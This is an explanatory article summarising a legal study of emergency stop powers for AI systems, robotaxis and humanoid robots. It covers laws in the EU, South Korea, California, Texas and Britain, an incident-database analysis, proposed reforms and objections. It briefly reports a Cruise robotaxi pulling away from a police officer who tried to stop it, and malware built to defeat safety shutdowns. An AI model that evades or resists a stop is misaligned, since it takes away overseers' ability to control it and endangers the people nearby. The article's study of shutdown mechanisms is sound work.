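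- a public authority can order a withdrawal or recall, and can act itself if the company does not.

A company may have up to 15 working days to comply with the authority's order. No public authority may use the stop button that Article 14 requires.

South Korean law gives officials a more direct power, allowing the head of any central government agency to ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to someone's life or body. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the law spreads the power across the whole government and no organisation exists to carry it out.

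On public roads, police officers and firefighters are the people most likely to need to stop a driverless car. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, set rules for how companies must work with them, starting in July 2026. Companies must keep an emergency telephone line open and fit each driverless car with a two-way voice link, so that a responder beside the car can speak to a remote operator. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

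Two minutes is quick enough to keep distant cars away from a fire, but much too slow to stop one that is about to drive over a hose. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.3 km in that time. A car with a flat battery also cannot leave when ordered to. The telephone line helps only if someone answers, which was the problem during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

Texas tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight among the new requirements. Perez cites a Texas law that requires the state to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation of any vehicle that is not in safe operating condition.

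Governments usually stop a fleet by suspending its authorisation, which takes much longer than an emergency stop. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. The suspension protected other people from the same fault but came too late to help her. A recall may not take any vehicles off the road. When the US road-safety regulator recalled more than two million Teslas in 2023, the company sent the cars a software update and drivers kept using them.

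Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also lets the government suspend an authorisation. For journeys with nobody in the car who could take over, it provides for licensed operators responsible for detecting and responding to problems. The public can then hold an identifiable company responsible, although the company still needs a way to stop the car.

In older industries, who may order a stop depends on how dangerous the stop is. Anybody may stop an escalator. In a California oil refinery, where an abrupt shutdown can cause an explosion or a toxic release, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit gives the order.

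On modern British trains, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who may carry on to a place where people can get out safely. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm but saw no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. If a robotaxi waits until it has left a tunnel to stop for a passenger, it should therefore confirm the request immediately and indicate where it will stop.

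### What evidence is enough?

A firefighter who sees a driverless car approaching a fire hose has enough evidence to stop that car. Stopping every car of the same model requires evidence that they share a fault, and the manufacturer usually holds most of that evidence.

Perez argues that AI law relies too heavily on companies to judge their own systems. Under the AI Act, a business that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if following the provider's instructions might create a risk. But the provider writes those instructions, and the business has no independent way to look for risks they don't cover. After a serious incident, the business must inform the provider before the authorities. Robotaxis fall under different rules but raise a similar problem: San Francisco could not check Waymo's account of the December stoppage.

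Aviation regulators have acted on incomplete evidence when the possible harm was large enough. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, they grounded the model within days, before anyone had established the cause. China acted first and the United States two days later. The American order let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, since they could not stop immediately.

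Courts can overturn a stop that is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the suspension because the government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The government then issued a second suspension with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A regulator that stops all humanoid robots because one model fell on someone could face a similar court challenge.

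The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop only after a defined incident had happened, so the Secretary could not act on a warning of a first accident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. This makes sense for a dangerous system, because otherwise the company could keep it running just by contesting the order. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and the company could then go to court.

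### Who may restart it, and what happens until then?

Perez found no AI law or policy that establishes who may authorise a stopped system to restart, or on what evidence. The Kill Switch bill also sets no conditions for restarting and no limit on how long an order lasts.

The EU's approval rules cover restarting a single automated car, but they allow it to restart on the basis of its own checks alone. A car that had misjudged a collision, as Cruise's did, could pass those checks and drive off.

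Aviation offers a better model for a whole fleet. The United States grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. The regulator then lifted the ban and listed the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. When the Boeing 787 had battery fires in 2013, its regulator also required a repair before further flight. In both cases, the aircraft's return depended on removing the danger rather than on a date or the end of the accident investigation.

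A machine can still be dangerous after it stops. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to stay pressurised. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. With the locomotive off, the air pressure slowly leaked away, and just before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the middle of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

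The firefighters had followed the railway's instructions, but switching off the locomotive removed part of what was holding the train. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on how to secure an unattended train. Perez cites these rules as an example of law governing the state a machine is left in after it stops. A driverless truck that needs power to hold its brakes would require the same kind of rule, and emergency crews would need to know that the brakes need power before cutting any cables.

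### How often anybody stops a harmful AI system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents according to fixed rules. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the remaining 1,213.

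| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by the company or organisation responsible | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical stop that acted at the time | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something it required was missing. Perez sorted these 632 by whether the missing part was technical, such as a sensor nobody had built, or legal and institutional, such as the authority to make a company use a control it already had.

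| Type of harm | Legal or institutional part missing | Technical part missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

For physical harms, the missing part was technical in 80 per cent of cases. But only 24 of those 51 cases involved moving machines (15 vehicles and 9 robots). Another 18 involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

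A second breakdown covers agentic systems, which pursue an objective over several steps with little supervision, as driverless cars and patrolling robots do. A technical part was missing in 30 cases, including 15 vehicles and 8 robots, and a legal part was missing in five. These numbers are small, but they fit the engineering evidence. A law that lets an official stop a humanoid achieves little if the humanoid cannot stop safely.

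The study has several weaknesses, most of which Perez acknowledges. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents an accident is unlikely to appear in it, so the study's 80 per cent figure is not the failure rate of emergency stops. The two models' answers matched in 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases where the answers matched, and 5 needed correcting. The study gives no measure of agreement on whether the missing part was legal or technical, and Perez had not planned in advance to break the results down by type of harm.

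Perez treated deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by definition, which also raised the legal total. If the 78 disputed cases settled by this rule were counted as technical instead, the overall legal share would fall from 80 to 68 per cent. The rule matters less for vehicles and robots.

The definition of a stop matters more for these machines, and Perez does not seem to apply it consistently. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete is not supposed to count, so a security robot that ran into a child at a shopping mall is coded as not stopped, even though the mall took its robots out of use within days. But Uber's suspension of testing after the fatal crash in Tempe and the grounding of the 737 MAX both count as stops. Perez reports that agentic systems were stopped in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for the least autonomous ones. Because stops can include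 withdrawals like these, the 32 per cent figure does not show how often emergency stops worked.

Perez classed the system as resisting a stop in only two incidents. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. Cruise said at the time that the car was moving to a safer place to pull over. If so, designers may want that kind of delay, but the officer had no way to tell why the car had pulled away.

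### What Perez proposes

Perez wants the law to do more than require a button. An AI agent may depend on a model, the tools it uses, two sets of servers, processors and a power supply, often under the control of different companies. Stopping one part can leave the others running. The main proposals are:

- **A duty to be able to stop.** Every company that controls one of these parts would have to maintain a way to stop it, and they would agree a joint plan before the system went into use.
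- **An emergency power.** A public agency could order cloud providers and similar companies to interrupt a specified activity to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would give reasons, expire after a short time unless renewed, and set the conditions for restarting.
- **Access to evidence.** Businesses that use an AI system could see how its provider had tested it, and they would report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities at the same time. Outside evaluators could inspect models and challenge findings.
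- **A manual stop.** Equipment under an AI agent's control would have a clearly marked control that anyone present could use to start a safe stop, without a password or training.
- **Preparation for failure.** Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service going without the AI. Some actions, such as large payments, would take effect only after a delay in which somebody could cancel them.

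The manual stop is the most useful of these measures for heavy machines, and the duty to maintain a working stop addresses the technical gap in the incident study. The emergency power would be less useful for a robot or car that makes its decisions on board, because cutting off a cloud provider might not affect it. Delaying irreversible actions works better for a bank transfer than for a moving truck. The nearest equivalent for a truck is driving slowly enough for someone to intervene.

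A law requiring robots to stop safely cannot by itself make that possible. Nobody can yet certify that a humanoid will stay upright as it stops when someone presses its button. If the law required a certified safe stop on every robot near the public, manufacturers might have to use wheeled bases or keep humanoids behind barriers until the engineering improved. That may be the right result, but legislators should understand this consequence before they pass such a law.

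### The case against a wider power to stop

The more people who can stop a machine, the more often somebody will stop it by mistake or for fun. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would make people fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

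Suppose each person with the power to stop a robotaxi misuses it once in 50 years. Then 70 remote assistants would make one or two wrongful stops a year, and 35,000 police officers and firefighters would make 700. Giving police and firefighters this power could still be worthwhile. If failing to stop a dangerous car does 50 times as much harm as a needless stop, 14 extra justified stops a year would make up for all 700 mistakes. The balance changes if each order can stop a whole fleet.

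The other objection is that a remote stop required by law gives attackers a target. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely, and was discovered only because it accidentally caused a shutdown. If the law made every manufacturer use the same remote stop, a single flaw could expose all their machines to attack.

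Some researchers want processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission. Perez sees this as a partial alternative to relying on companies to report their own problems. An expired permission might interrupt service at a data centre, but in a walking robot or a car on a motorway it would trigger a stop, as a missed heartbeat signal does. Anyone who blocked the renewal could therefore force the machine to stop.

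Perez recognises both dangers and wants systems to check who sent an order and whether that person has the authority to give it. The objections apply most strongly to a remote power over many machines at once, and much less to a button on the machine or at the edge of its work area, where a prankster has to be present and can stop only one machine. A legislator could reasonably require the local stop first. A remote stop could follow for machines that nobody can safely approach, provided that it can do nothing except stop them, affects one machine at a time, and leaves each in a state that the manufacturer has shown to be safe.
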